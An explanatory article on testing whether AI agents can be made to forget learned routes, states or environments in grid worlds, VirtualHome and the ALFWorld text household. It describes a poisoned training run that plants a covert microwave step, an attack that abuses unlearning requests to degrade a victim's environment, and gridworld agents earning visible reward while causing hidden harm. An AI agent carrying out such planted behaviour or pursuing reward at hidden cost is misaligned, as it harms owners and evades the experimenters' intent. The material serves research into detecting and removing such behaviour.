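# Testing whether AI agents can be made to forget learned behaviours in grid worlds and simulated households

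## What does it mean to make an agent forget, and why test it in simulation?

Agent unlearning means making a trained AI agent forget something specific it has learned, such as a place it visits or a route it follows, without retraining it from scratch. It grew out of machine unlearning, which began with the narrower problem of removing one person's data from a model already trained on it. Researchers mostly test agent unlearning in small simulated worlds. Some are grids of square cells, where the agent moves one cell at a time. Others are households that exist only as text, where the agent reads a description of a room and types a command in response.

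### What an agent learns

An agent observes an environment and chooses actions, and its designers judge it by the results. For example, *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, 2026) includes the log of a short run in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, where the agent's task is to put an alarm clock on a desk. The agent starts in the middle of a room with a bed, a desk, five drawers, a dresser and a bin. It goes to the dresser, takes the alarm clock, goes to the desk and puts the clock down. The first three actions earn nothing, and the fourth earns 10 points, after which the episode ends.

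The points are the reward, a number the environment returns after each action. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far. The trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in the episode. An agent can complete the same task through different trajectories. In a second run that Shi and Wang print, the agent first opens an empty drawer, then delivers the same clock in six steps for the same reward.

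Training changes the policy so that it earns more reward, which is why the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning. Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TrajDeleter*, give the example of an agent that controls a car. It accelerates at a red light, receives a negative reward, and updates its policy to avoid doing so again. The quantity that training pushes up is typically the discounted return,

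R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where τ is the trajectory, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, say, the four-step delivery is worth 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, and the six-step delivery 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. An agent trained on this measure would come to prefer the direct trip to the dresser.

*Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes agents in which a neural network estimates the return from each available action. Such an agent's knowledge of a place is spread across the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so there is no entry for the dresser that someone could find and delete.

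In a language-model agent, by contrast, a large language model reads the situation as text and writes the next command, and the model's weights may never change. In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study agents of this kind, whose owner can send the model prompts but cannot access its internals. Such an agent still improves with practice because it saves states, actions and rewards in a memory file and feeds them back to the model in later prompts.

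Erasing a few lines from a memory file isn't quite enough to make an agent forget, because an agent that returns to the same place will write the lines again. The owner also has to steer its behaviour through the prompt. If the information is also in the weights, each copy can restore the other. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "backflow". The model regenerates a deleted fact and saves it to memory, or a leftover summary in memory reintroduces the fact to a model that had lost it. They worked with medical questions, not household tasks, but the same loop can occur in any agent whose model writes to a memory. Not all language-model agents have fixed weights, either. Shi and Wang started from models that had been further trained on household tasks, so their agents' habits lie in the weights.

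### The retraining ideal

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A company can easily delete a record from its database, but any model it trained on that record may have memorised it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict definition of unlearning. It divides the training data into a forget set, which must be removed, and a retain set, which stays. Unlearning succeeds if training on all the data and then removing the forget set's influence yields the same distribution of models as training on the retain set alone. The definition uses distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data usually end with different weights, so there is no single correct model to compare against.

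The simplest way to meet this standard is to retrain the model from scratch on the retain set, but this is slow and expensive for a large model. Nobody can simply subtract the deleted record's contribution, because each update to the weights builds on all the updates before it. Bourtoule and colleagues sped up retraining by training separate models on separate portions of the data and combining their predictions, so that only the model that saw the deleted record has to be retrained. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures. Many later methods adjust the trained model directly and only approximate the result of full retraining, which remains the ideal.

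For an agent, the counterpart of the retrained model is a reference agent, trained in the same way but never exposed to what it is supposed to forget. This ideal is harder to define for an agent because its training data come partly from its own behaviour. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a system that serves users one after another, for instance by recommending products, and learns from each. If the fifth user asks for deletion, the sixth user's record may also be affected, because without the fifth user the system would have used a different policy with the sixth, who might have responded differently.

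Their definition requires the same distribution of results as if a placeholder had replaced the fifth user from the start. To make sense of this, they model each user as a tree of that user's responses to every possible sequence of actions. A real log contains only one branch of the tree, but in a simulator an experimenter can start over and follow another.

### Why a course of action is hard to remove

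Most work on unlearning in language models aims to stop a model from saying certain things, such as a private detail or a dangerous recipe. Shi and Wang argue that this is not enough for agents, because an agent can answer every question as if it had forgotten a fact and still carry out the corresponding actions.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical case of poisoning, in which someone has tampered with the training examples. Suppose the agent learns the alarm-clock task from a doctored run. In that run, the agent puts the clock on the desk as it should, but between two legitimate steps it also starts the microwave, which the task doesn't require and which smuggles out a hidden object. Because the clock reaches the desk, the run earns a positive reward, and training reinforces the microwave step along with the rest. Later, in a task that has nothing to do with alarm clocks, the agent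 picks up an egg and moves to a desk. This resembles a moment in the middle of the doctored run, so the agent starts the microwave again.

Making the agent forget how to run a microwave would not help, because heating food is one of its jobs. The action is harmless in itself and objectionable only in certain contexts. The order of actions also matters, since going to the desk is useful only if the agent already holds the clock. Methods designed for text usually split a run into separate prompt-response pairs and suppress each pair independently. Shi and Wang object that this discards the dependence between steps.

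They conclude that the whole trajectory is the smallest meaningful thing to remove. Their own example does not quite support this. The trouble in the egg task comes from a fragment of a trajectory, the microwave step in a certain kind of situation, and an agent could stop reproducing the full alarm-clock run while keeping that fragment. A complete trajectory may therefore be too narrow a target here, though a single action is clearly too broad.

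### What the agent is supposed to lose

*Secure Forgetting* distinguishes three main kinds of forget target (states, trajectories and environments) and adds a fourth, the task type, in its household tests.

| Forget target | Household example | What should go |
|---|---|---|
| State | One particular cabinet | Any use of that cabinet |
| Trajectory | A learned order of visiting places | The sequence, though not the places in it |
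| Task type | Heating tasks | The performance of any such task |
| Environment | Rooms that contain a bed | Whatever the agent learned in such rooms |

After state unlearning, the agent must avoid the cabinet altogether, whereas after trajectory unlearning it may still visit the cabinet, the fridge and the sink, but not in the forgotten order. Forgetting a state can therefore conflict with the retained tasks, which the agent should perform as well as before. If the only mug in the house is in the forbidden cabinet, the agent cannot both avoid the cabinet and fetch the mug. Forgetting a trajectory causes fewer conflicts because most tasks allow more than one route. In the six-step alarm-clock run described above, which took place after unlearning, the agent no longer goes straight to the dresser but still gets the clock to the desk.

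The two research groups use the phrase "task type" for opposite demands. When Ye and colleagues make an agent unlearn heating tasks, it should stop doing them. When Shi and Wang select a task type such as cleaning, they collect 650 tasks with a recorded trajectory for each, and the agent should still complete all 650, but by other sequences of actions. Researchers also disagree about whether a successfully unlearned agent should refuse, blunder about, or act like a newcomer in a forgotten room.

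### Reasons for removal

Researchers most often cite privacy as the reason to make an agent forget. In one scenario from *Secure Forgetting*, a domestic robot has repeatedly gone from the living room to the medication cabinet after hearing its owner mention pills. Anyone who gains remote access to the robot could watch it make the trip and infer that the owner is ill. In another, a self-driving car has learned the locations of private homes, and one of the owners invokes the right to erasure. People can have a privacy claim even if they never supplied data in the ordinary sense. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye and colleagues discuss the privacy of the environment's owner, whose premises the agent has learned by moving around in them. People who teach robots by demonstration have a more familiar claim, since they may later withdraw their consent.

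An agent's knowledge can go out of date. *Secure Forgetting* describes a delivery drone that learned to fly through a coastal industrial zone. The authorities later closed the zone and restricted its airspace, which made the drone's old routes useless and its knowledge of the site a security risk.

Other training examples were bad from the beginning. Besides poisoned runs like the one with the microwave, Gong and colleagues mention trajectories whose copyright is unclear. Ranjan (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, adds unsafe and spurious behaviours in robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions.

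The reason for removal affects how strict the standard should be. Bourtoule and colleagues set poisoning aside because a poisoned model needs only to lose the damage, while their privacy guarantee requires that the deleted record contribute nothing. An operator who wants the microwave step gone has no particular need for an agent indistinguishable from one that never saw the doctored run, but a homeowner with a medical secret might need one. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) define unlearning to cover both behaviours and knowledge, but they consider privacy its most viable use because the target is a set of identifiable data points. A broad capability is harder to remove because a model may rebuild it from what it retains. By that reasoning, a single recorded route should be easier to remove than a whole type of task.

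The household and drone cases are scenarios that researchers constructed to motivate their work, and not deletion requests that anyone actually received.

### Why researchers begin in simulation

A half-trained agent can do damage in the physical world, as Gong and colleagues point out, and a half-unlearned one presumably can too. A more common obstacle is the labour that physical tests require. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, tested unlearning on a real robot arm that had learned to move a cup by imitating 130 human demonstrations. Thirty of these taught it to let go in the wrong spot and topple the cup. For each version of the policy, the team ran 20 trials of up to 25 seconds from a fixed set of starting positions, then scored the videos without knowing which version they were watching. They had to test the versions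 one after another, and they acknowledge that changes in conditions between sessions could be mistaken for differences between policies.

A policy that the team had edited to remove the bad habit succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and a policy retrained without the bad demonstrations succeeded in all 20. These are too few trials to tell whether the edit is as good as retraining or noticeably worse. If two policies were equally reliable and failed twice between them in 40 trials, both failures would come from the same policy nearly half the time.

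Shi and Wang, by contrast, run each of their 3,553 ALFWorld tasks five times, so scoring one version of one agent takes 17,765 runs. Each run of a task can start in exactly the same room, and the log records every observation, action and reward. The simulator tracks the alarm clock's position and awards the 10 points when the clock reaches the desk, whereas with the robot arm someone has to watch the video and decide whether the cup stayed upright.

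## How do the grid worlds and household simulators work?

Each of these simulators keeps a full description of a small world, shows the agent part of it, and updates the description after every action. The worlds differ mainly in how much the agent can see and how much a single action accomplishes, and both affect what an experimenter can ask the agent to forget.

### Grids of cells

The simplest testbed is the grid world that Ye and colleagues built for *Reinforcement Unlearning*. The agent has to reach a destination by moving up, down, left or right around obstacles. The program places the obstacles at random, and a person then checks each grid for cells that no agent could reach because obstacles enclose them. The grids range from 5×5 to 15×15 cells, and the team tried 10, 15 and 20 obstacles in a 10×10 grid.

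The agent receives ten numbers that summarise the relevant features of the grid, rather than a picture of it. A small neural network turns these into four numbers, one for each direction. In one grid, a trained agent took about 19 steps on average and ended with a total reward of −44, so moves or collisions evidently reduce the reward.

The agent trains on 20 grids. It has the same four moves in each, but the obstacles are in different places, so a step to the right may be clear in one grid and blocked in another. The agent is meant to forget one whole grid and retain what it learned on the other 19. The team kept five more grids out of training to test the agent in places it had never visited. They did not use well-known test games such as the Atari collection because each game has only one environment, and a forgetting test needs several.

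The agent's owner specifies what the agent should forget by letting it wander through the grid again and collect new experience. If the grid no longer exists, the owner needs stored records of the agent's moves, labelled by grid. In a side experiment, Ye and colleagues trained an agent in a single grid and chose one trajectory for it to forget, written as a list of situations and the move the agent made in each.

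A single trajectory is a very narrow target for forgetting in an open grid, because many other routes are equally short. The shortest routes between opposite corners of an empty 5×5 grid take four moves down and four to the right, in any order, which gives 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 routes. In a 15×15 grid there are about 40 million. Obstacles block many of them, but an agent that loses one route can often take another of the same length.

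For *Secure Forgetting*, the same group built a second grid for language-model agents. Each cell may contain an obstacle, a treasure or nothing, and the agent must collect all the treasures. The order of collection now matters as well as the path, and an agent can collect four treasures, for example, in 24 orders. Before unlearning, the agents always finished, taking about 20 steps.

The owner can ask the agent to forget a cell, a route or a whole grid. The tests went up to ten cells, three routes or three grids at a time. Forgetting a cell that contained a treasure would make the task impossible. The agents finished every task after forgetting a cell, so the forgotten cells presumably contained no treasure.

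### Homes and mazes seen through a camera

In two other testbeds from *Reinforcement Unlearning*, VirtualHome and MazeExplorer, the agent receives an image of 140 by 120 pixels instead of the list of numbers. A neural network of a type common in image recognition maps the image to a move. VirtualHome simulates everyday activities in a home. MazeExplorer generates three-dimensional mazes in which the agent has to collect a set number of keys.

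VirtualHome can simulate several agents and many household activities, but Ye and colleagues gave their agent only the same four moves as in the grid: forward, backward, left and right. With those moves it can't open a cupboard or heat a meal. The test is therefore a navigation task in a simulated home, and the agent must again forget a whole environment.

Pictures add a difficulty, because a corridor in the maze to be forgotten may look almost the same as a corridor in a maze the agent should remember. The network would then receive nearly the same input in both places and tend to output the same move. Any change that worsens the agent's performance in the first maze could easily worsen it in the second too. This would be over-unlearning, the loss of abilities the agent was meant to keep.

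The group also used the word "environment" for more than physical places. In a test with film recommendations, each user counts as an environment, so forgetting an environment means forgetting one user's tastes. The agent observes which films the user has watched and how the user rated them. Its action is to recommend another film, and its reward is the user's rating of that film.

### ALFWorld, a household in text

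ALFWorld is the most detailed household in these tests, although its agents work only with text. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) created it as a text version of ALFRED, an earlier benchmark in which an agent views a rendered house through a camera and carries out household tasks. An ALFWorld agent can type "go to microwave 1" instead of turning, tilting its camera and moving ahead in small steps, as an ALFRED agent does. The command "heat" likewise covers a series of physical actions, such as putting a mug in the microwave and starting it.

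An agent was meant to learn to plan in text and then apply its plans in the visual house. Training ran about seven times as fast in text as in the visual house (6.1 episodes per second against 0.9), because the computer didn't have to draw the rooms or simulate their physics.

The program stores a room as a set of facts. Suppose the agent stands in front of a closed microwave with a mug inside. The program records where the agent and the mug are, that the microwave is closed and that it can open. When the agent types "open microwave 1", the program replaces "closed" with "open" and changes nothing else. It then fills in a sentence template to describe the result. If a command fails or changes nothing, the agent reads only "Nothing happens".

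The agent has no access to this set of facts. At the start it reads which furniture and appliances the room contains, but not where the smaller objects are. It must go to a table to see what is on it, and it must also open a drawer if the drawer is closed. Each reply describes only the effect of the last command and the agent's current location, so the agent has to keep track of where it has already looked.

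The available commands vary slightly between studies. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. The original version also has commands for examining something and for checking what the agent is carrying. In the logs that Shi and Wang print, "move" replaces "put". A trajectory recorded in one version may therefore fail to match the same behaviour in another because the wording differs.

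Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train their agent by reward alone, but it made almost no progress. The agent had to write each command piece by piece, and they estimated its chance of randomly producing a valid ten-piece command at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. They trained it to imitate a rule-based expert instead.

The game engine can also list the commands possible at a given moment, known as admissible commands. Shridhar and colleagues also tried using this list, but their agents quickly overfitted to the training games and didn't learn, for example, that some actions have to come before others. Shi and Wang give their language-model agent the list at every step, so it only has to choose a command from it.

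ALFWorld has 120 rooms, divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms, and six types of task.

| Task type | Example | Training tasks | Tasks in unseen rooms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pick and place | Put a plate on the coffee table | 790 | 24 |
| Pick two and place | Put two pencils in a drawer | 813 | 17 |
| Clean and place | Clean a knife and put it in a drawer | 650 | 31 |
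| Heat and place | Heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | 459 | 23 |
| Cool and place | Cool a mug and put it in a cabinet | 533 | 21 |
| Examine in light | Examine a book under a lamp | 308 | 18 |
| Total | | 3,553 | 134 |

Another 140 evaluation tasks take place in rooms from the training set, but with the objects in different places or different numbers. Shridhar and colleagues allowed their agent 50 commands per episode.

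The two groups that study forgetting in ALFWorld use different parts of it. Shi and Wang use the 3,553 training tasks, while Ye and colleagues use 134 tasks, the same number as in the unseen rooms. The agents in *Secure Forgetting* learn by saving their experience to a memory file, so a room is no longer unseen once they have practised in it. The smaller set also makes small changes harder to detect. If it follows the original split, only 23 of its tasks involve heating, so one task changes the result for that category by more than four percentage points.

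Shi and Wang rerun the training tasks with every object where it was before, so an agent could succeed by replaying a memorised sequence of commands. It is hard to tell from the commands alone whether the agent is doing this or responding to what it observes. Shridhar and colleagues concluded that memorising action sequences doesn't work, because an agent that received no feedback about its surroundings solved none of the tasks in the visual house, even in familiar rooms. But the objects in their tests had moved since training, so a memorised sequence would have led the agent to the wrong places.

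### One episode, command by command

For example, in the alarm-clock trajectory from before unlearning, Shi and Wang's agent reads a list of the nine places it can go in the bedroom and the instruction "put some alarmclock on desk". The list doesn't include a clock, so the agent has to guess where to look. It writes a few sentences of reasoning before each command, and here it decides that drawers and dressers are likely places.

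The agent's first command is "go to dresser 1". The program moves the agent there and reports an alarm clock, a CD, two credit cards and a pencil. The objects lie on top of the dresser, so it doesn't need to open anything.

The agent now has 16 admissible commands. It can go to any of the other eight places, pick up any of the five objects, examine the dresser, look around or check what it is carrying. It chooses "take alarmclock 1 from dresser 1", and the program confirms that the agent has the clock.

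The third command is "go to desk 1". The agent arrives and reads that the desk holds a book, another CD, a phone, a lamp and two keychains. It then types "move alarmclock 1 to desk 1". The goal is now met, so the program awards the 10 points and ends the episode.

This run is as short as possible, because the agent has to reach the clock, take it, reach the desk and put the clock down. Unless there is a second clock in the room, it is also the only way to do the task in four commands. In a grid, an agent can usually choose among many short paths between two cells, but here "go to desk 1" covers the whole distance from the dresser in a single command. To avoid this trajectory and still deliver the clock, the agent has to add at least one command that the task doesn't require. It might open an empty drawer, as it did in the run after unlearning, or look around the room and then carry on as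 before.

### Specifying a target in ALFWorld

Shi and Wang use recorded runs like this one as forget targets, with at least one for every task in the forget set. In one setting, the forget set is a whole task type, such as the 650 cleaning tasks, and they retain the other 2,903 tasks. In the other, they draw 100 tasks at random from all six types and retain 3,453. Of the 650 cleaning runs, 55 failed, so some of the targets are mistakes that a competent agent would avoid anyway.

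In *Secure Forgetting*, the owner writes a request in ordinary English, and a second language model turns it into instructions for the agent. In one example, the owner asks how to stop the agent from using "cabinet 6" while it puts a cool mug in a cabinet. ALFWorld numbers furniture separately in each room, so the sixth cabinet in another kitchen is also called "cabinet 6". An instruction that mentions only that name would stop the agent from using either cabinet.

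Environments raise a similar problem. Under one instruction, the agent must recognise a forgotten bedroom by its contents, including a bed, a second desk and certain drawers. Another bedroom with the same furniture would fit that description, and the agent could not use the opening text to tell the two rooms apart.

The example for trajectories fits the simulator less well. The agent is supposed to break its usual search order and try the farthest places first, but an ALFWorld agent can't perceive distance, and every "go to" takes one command. In the instruction, the bin and the fridge are examples of far places, and the cabinets are described as more relevant. "Farthest" therefore seems to mean "least promising", but even that is doubtful, since the agent may need the fridge to cool the mug.

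### How small worlds came to test safety

Researchers used grids to study AI safety several years before they used them to study unlearning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced eight small environments, each designed around a particular way a trained agent can go wrong. In several of them, the agent trains on a visible reward while the experimenters keep a hidden performance score, which measures how well the agent does what they actually want.

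In one of these grids, a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out again. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The visible reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, but the hidden score also deducts points for the stuck box. Two standard learning agents took the quickest route, and their visible rewards did not reflect the penalty.

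Forgetting tests sometimes need a second score for much the same reason. The alarm-clock agent earns 10 points whether it repeats the trajectory it was meant to forget or finds another, so its reward doesn't show whether it has forgotten anything. The destination grid is an exception because Ye and colleagues define forgetting there as doing badly, so a low reward is the intended result.

More recent safety tests take place in simulated households. *IS-Bench* (2025) puts agents that act on camera images into 161 scenarios containing 388 safety risks. It scores agents on whether they take precautions at the right moment, such as turning off a stove after cooking, because a kitchen may have been dangerous during an episode even if it is safe at the end. *SafePlan-Bench* (2025) tests whether language-model agents make safe plans for everyday tasks and groups the tasks by hazard, such as fire.

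These tests measure whether an agent behaves safely, whatever it learned before. A forgetting test needs an agent with a known habit, and it compares the agent's behaviour before and after an attempt to remove that habit. An agent that never learned to take the clock from the dresser can't be used to test whether it has forgotten to do so, however safely it behaves. The habit may also be harmless, as in the alarm-clock run. Success on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of success on the other, since an agent could completely forget a poisoned microwave step and still leave the stove on.

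### What the simulators leave out

ALFWorld omits much of what makes housework hard for a robot. Its agent never bumps into a chair or drops a mug, and it can put a large pot into a small microwave because the program doesn't always check sizes. ALFWorld also leaves out ALFRED's tasks that involve slicing food or using portable containers such as bowls. Even when the text agent is connected to the visual house, a separate planner uses a ready-made map to find the shortest path to the destination the agent chooses in each "go to" command.

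ALFWorld's lack of people matters more for testing forgetting. It can't reproduce the medication-cabinet scenario from *Secure Forgetting* because it has no owner for the agent to overhear and no intruder to watch the agent. An experimenter can make an agent stop visiting a particular cabinet, but the visits wouldn't have revealed anything private.

| World | What the agent receives | Actions | Goal | Forget target | What is missing |
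|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination grid | Ten numbers | Four moves | Reach a destination | One of 20 grids; a trajectory in a side test | Vision, motor control, objects to handle, people |
| Treasure grid | Text | Moves between cells | Collect every treasure | A cell, a route or a grid | Vision, motor control, people |
| VirtualHome, as tested | An image | Four moves | Complete a navigation task | A whole home environment | Handling of objects, fine motor control, interaction with people |
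| MazeExplorer, as tested | An image | Four moves | Collect a set number of keys | A whole maze | Fine motor control, household objects, people |
| ALFWorld | Text about the room and the last action | About ten kinds of command | Complete one of six types of household task | An object, a recorded run, a task type or a kind of room | Vision, motor control, distance, people |

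## What should an agent do once it has forgotten?

Suppose the owner of the alarm-clock agent wants it to forget the bedroom. Afterwards, the agent might blunder around the room, search it as if for the first time, avoid the dresser, or deliver the clock by a different route. Researchers have proposed each of these behaviours as the sign of successful forgetting, and an agent that meets one definition can easily fail another.

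### Doing badly in the forgotten place

In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye and colleagues define forgetting an environment as "performing deterioratively in that environment". In each state s (a situation the agent can be in), their agents estimate Q, the discounted return they can expect, for every available move. Unlearning replaces the old policy π with a new policy π′ that serves two goals:

minimise ‖Q_π′(s)‖∞ for states s in the forgotten environment

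minimise ‖Q_π′(s) − Q_π(s)‖∞ for all other states

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest absolute value in a list, here four estimates, one per move. The first goal is to shrink the estimates in the forgotten grid, and the second is to keep the estimates elsewhere unchanged.

Ye and colleagues describe the first goal as minimising the reward the agent collects, but their formula pushes the agent's estimates of total reward towards zero. Total rewards in their grid are negative, so an agent might start with estimates of −20 for a good move and −60 for a bad one. Both would end up near zero, leaving the agent no reason to prefer either move. The formula therefore favours aimless behaviour over the worst possible performance, which fits their remark that the agent should behave randomly in the forgotten environment.

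Forgetting one environment conflicts with retaining another when the two look the same to the agent, because it can't both lose and keep the same estimate.

The definition makes most sense when an environment's layout is secret. Ye and colleagues imagine an adversary who watches the agent move and tries to work out the map. The adversary can learn the layout from an agent that walks confidently around every obstacle, but learns little from one that moves aimlessly.

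### Behaving like an agent that never learned

*Secure Forgetting* contains a different general definition. There, Ye and colleagues call unlearning successful if

d(π_θ(a | s; x′) ‖ π_ref(a | s)) ≤ ε.

The first term is the probability that the unlearned agent takes action a in state s, given its altered prompt x′. The second is the same probability for a reference agent that was never exposed to the forgotten information. The function d measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and ε is a small tolerance. For example, d can be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p × ln(p/q) over all the actions, where p is the unlearned agent's probability and q the reference agent's. It is zero only when the two agents give every action the same probability.

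Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, set a stricter standard for image classifiers. They require zero divergence in anything an attacker could compute from the network's weights, not only in its outputs. They also point out that a useless network can meet this standard, since overwriting every weight with a fixed constant erases the deleted data along with everything else the network learned. A definition of this kind must therefore also require that the network still works on what it should retain.

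Nguyen-Tang and Arora likewise allow no tolerance in their placeholder definition. In symbols, with A for the learning algorithm, U for the unlearning procedure, z₁ to z_T for the users and z′ for the placeholder, they require that

U(A(z₁, …, z_T), z_t, z′) and A(z₁, …, z_{t−1}, z′, z_{t+1}, …, z_T)

have the same probability distribution. They prefer an exact match because it is hard to know how small ε must be to protect anyone.

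The choice of reference agent can also affect how an unlearning method scores. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reviews an objection to the retraining standard, which is that retraining with different settings can produce different models, so a good unlearning method may score poorly for failing to match one particular retrained model.

### Staying away, or going another way

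For particular targets, *Secure Forgetting* replaces the comparison with outright bans. To forget a set of states, the agent must satisfy

Mem′(s) = ∅ for every forgotten state s

T(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i; Mem′) = 0 whenever s_{i+1} is a forgotten state.

Mem′ is the agent's memory after unlearning, and T is the probability of passing from one state to the next. A further condition leaves all other transitions unchanged. But T belongs to the environment, so deleting the agent's memory doesn't change it. The second line makes sense only if it means that the agent never chooses an action that leads to a forgotten state.

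When an agent must forget a trajectory, Ye and colleagues intend only to stop it from visiting the same places in the same order, but their formula is stricter. It erases the trajectory from memory and also sets the probability of every step along the route to zero. If the old route ran from the fridge to the sink to a cabinet, the agent could not go straight from the fridge to the sink even on an unrelated errand.

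Shi and Wang instead judge the agent by the tasks it completes. After unlearning, it must no longer reproduce any forget trajectory, and its success rate must hold up on every task, including those whose trajectories it forgot. They check the first requirement with

EM(τ′, τᶠ) = 1 if the two action sequences are identical, and 0 otherwise,

where τᶠ is the trajectory to forget and τ′ is a new rollout. Exact match is the average over five rollouts per task. This definition suits an errand that is still useful although the recorded way of doing it is not.

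The two requirements can conflict when the agent knows only one way to do a task. After unlearning, the success rate fell from 100% to 92.94% on the cleaning tasks whose recorded runs had succeeded. Shi and Wang attribute the drop to the agent having learned no other successful path.

In an appendix to *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye and colleagues take a similar approach when the target is a single trajectory. They lower the estimated value of the moves along that route so that the agent picks others, and try to leave the remaining estimates unchanged. They add that the number of steps matters less here. An agent can forget a route in this sense and still reach its destination as quickly as before.

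### The agent retrained from scratch

*Reinforcement Unlearning* itself provides the strongest evidence against equating forgetting with poor performance. Ye and colleagues removed one environment from the training set, trained a new agent from scratch on the rest, and tested it in the environment it had never seen. It performed almost as well there as the original agent, whether the environment came from the grid world, VirtualHome or MazeExplorer. An agent can learn from other grids to avoid obstacles and head for the destination, and this general skill is enough in a new grid.

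So in these worlds, an agent does well in places it never learned, but an agent that had "forgotten" a grid did worse there than in grids that were new to it. After Ye and colleagues reduced its value estimates, its average number of steps in the forgotten grid rose from 19.34 to 55.8, and its total reward fell from −44 to −273.5. Its performance held up in the five grids they had kept out of training.

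Ye and colleagues kept their definition and concluded that ordinary retraining fails to achieve forgetting. They then devised a second baseline, "non-transferable" learning from scratch, which does meet their definition. The new agent trains on stored experience from every environment, including the one it is supposed to forget. For most of this experience, training reduces the usual squared error,

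(r + γ max Q(next state) − Q(current state, move))²,

which measures how badly the value estimates fit the rewards. For experience from the forgotten environment, the sign is reversed, so training increases the error. The resulting agent did considerably worse in that environment and stayed effective elsewhere. But it had to study the forgotten grid in order to fail in it, so it can't stand in for an agent that never saw the grid.

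Gong and colleagues combine the same two ideas in *TrajDeleter*. Their formal goal is an agent that behaves as if it had trained without the deleted trajectories. They then interpret forgetting as worse performance in the states those trajectories pass through. They check the result by comparing the unlearned agent with agents trained on the deleted trajectories, and count low similarity as success. However, an agent could differ from those agents and still not behave like one that never had the data.

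When an agent is made to forget an environment, *Secure Forgetting* requires it to earn less reward there than before, "as if it has never seen this environment". With instructions in ordinary English, language-model agents needed 57 to 61 steps in a treasure grid they had been made to forget, up from about 20. Ye and colleagues interpret this as the exploration of a first-time visitor, but they don't report how many steps an agent takes on a real first visit, so their interpretation is untested.

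They did build a never-exposed agent for a different comparison, of how often agents entered a particular cell. Before unlearning, agents entered it in 97% to 99% of runs. Afterwards, with the same kind of instructions, they entered it in 1% or 2% of runs, as did the never-exposed agent.

That last figure is odd, because the test was meant to use tasks whose best solution passes through the cell. An agent that had merely never learned about the cell would have good reason to enter it. Ye and colleagues probably left the cell out of the never-exposed agent's instructions during the test as well as during training. If so, this reference agent had little chance of choosing the cell, and the comparison can't distinguish an agent that never learned about a place from one that avoids it.

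### Familiarity and privacy

Ye and colleagues defend their definition in *Reinforcement Unlearning* with the common-sense observation that people find things quickly in a place they know well, but not in one they have forgotten. They add that the retraining standard from ordinary machine learning need not apply, because agents learn through sequences of decisions, and that their aim is to protect sensitive information. They acknowledge as a limitation that other definitions might yield different results.

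The argument from familiarity works where an agent has to search. In the ALFWorld bedroom, an agent that remembers the clock is on the dresser needs four commands. A newcomer that checked the eight places other than the desk in random order would find it after 4.5 visits on average, using about 7.5 commands, plus any needed to open drawers. But in the destination grid, the agent receives the relevant features of the grid as it goes, and results from the retrained agent showed that familiarity gave almost no advantage. Even in the bedroom, the argument supports only a modest decline in performance, to the newcomer's level, rather than making the agent as aimless as possible.

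The privacy argument for poor performance depends on what the adversary wants to know. Poor performance does seem to help against someone trying to reconstruct the map. In one 5×5 grid, Ye and colleagues could reconstruct 50% of the layout from the agent's behaviour before unlearning and only 20% afterwards. An agent retrained from scratch might well reveal more than 20%, since it would steer round the real obstacles. But it would be reacting to what it observes at that moment, so any competent agent placed in the grid would reveal as much.

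Another adversary may want to know whether someone requested a deletion, and poor performance can reveal this. If an agent copes in every grid but one, including grids it has never visited, the adversary can infer which one it was told to forget. Golatkar and colleagues warn of this "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues want a model's error on deleted data to be only as high as that of a retrained model, because a higher error can expose what was deleted. They want maximal error only when removing biases, where the model should never repeat what it learned. Ye and colleagues cite this work for the idea that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application. Yet they give privacy as their motive and choose a definition much closer to the one Kurmanji and colleagues recommend for bias.

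Ye and colleagues note in *Secure Forgetting* that an adversary who sees an agent repeatedly take a worse route to avoid a cell can infer that the agent has unlearned it. The inference fails only if an agent that never encountered the cell would behave in much the same way.

Equating forgetting with damage also allows sabotage. *Data Duplication* (2025) describes an attacker whose environment resembles a victim's. When the attacker asks the agent's owner to erase the attacker's environment, the agent also gets worse in the victim's. If the owner aimed for a reference agent instead, the request could remove only what the attacker's data had contributed.

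### One agent, four verdicts

For example, an agent in an empty 3×3 grid starts at the bottom left, and its destination is at the top right. It has learned to go right, right, up, up, which takes it through the bottom-right corner. Someone who lives in that corner asks the owner to make the agent forget.

Suppose a reference agent, trained only in other grids, picks at random whenever two moves both bring it closer to the destination. It always arrives in four moves. It reaches the corner only if two random choices both take it toward the corner, which happens in ½ × ½ = ¼ of its trips.

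The unlearned agent behaves the same way, except that it always goes up from the middle of the bottom row. It never enters the corner or repeats the old route, and it still arrives in four moves. It therefore passes if forgetting means avoiding a state or finishing by another route, but fails if forgetting means performing badly, because it is as fast as before.

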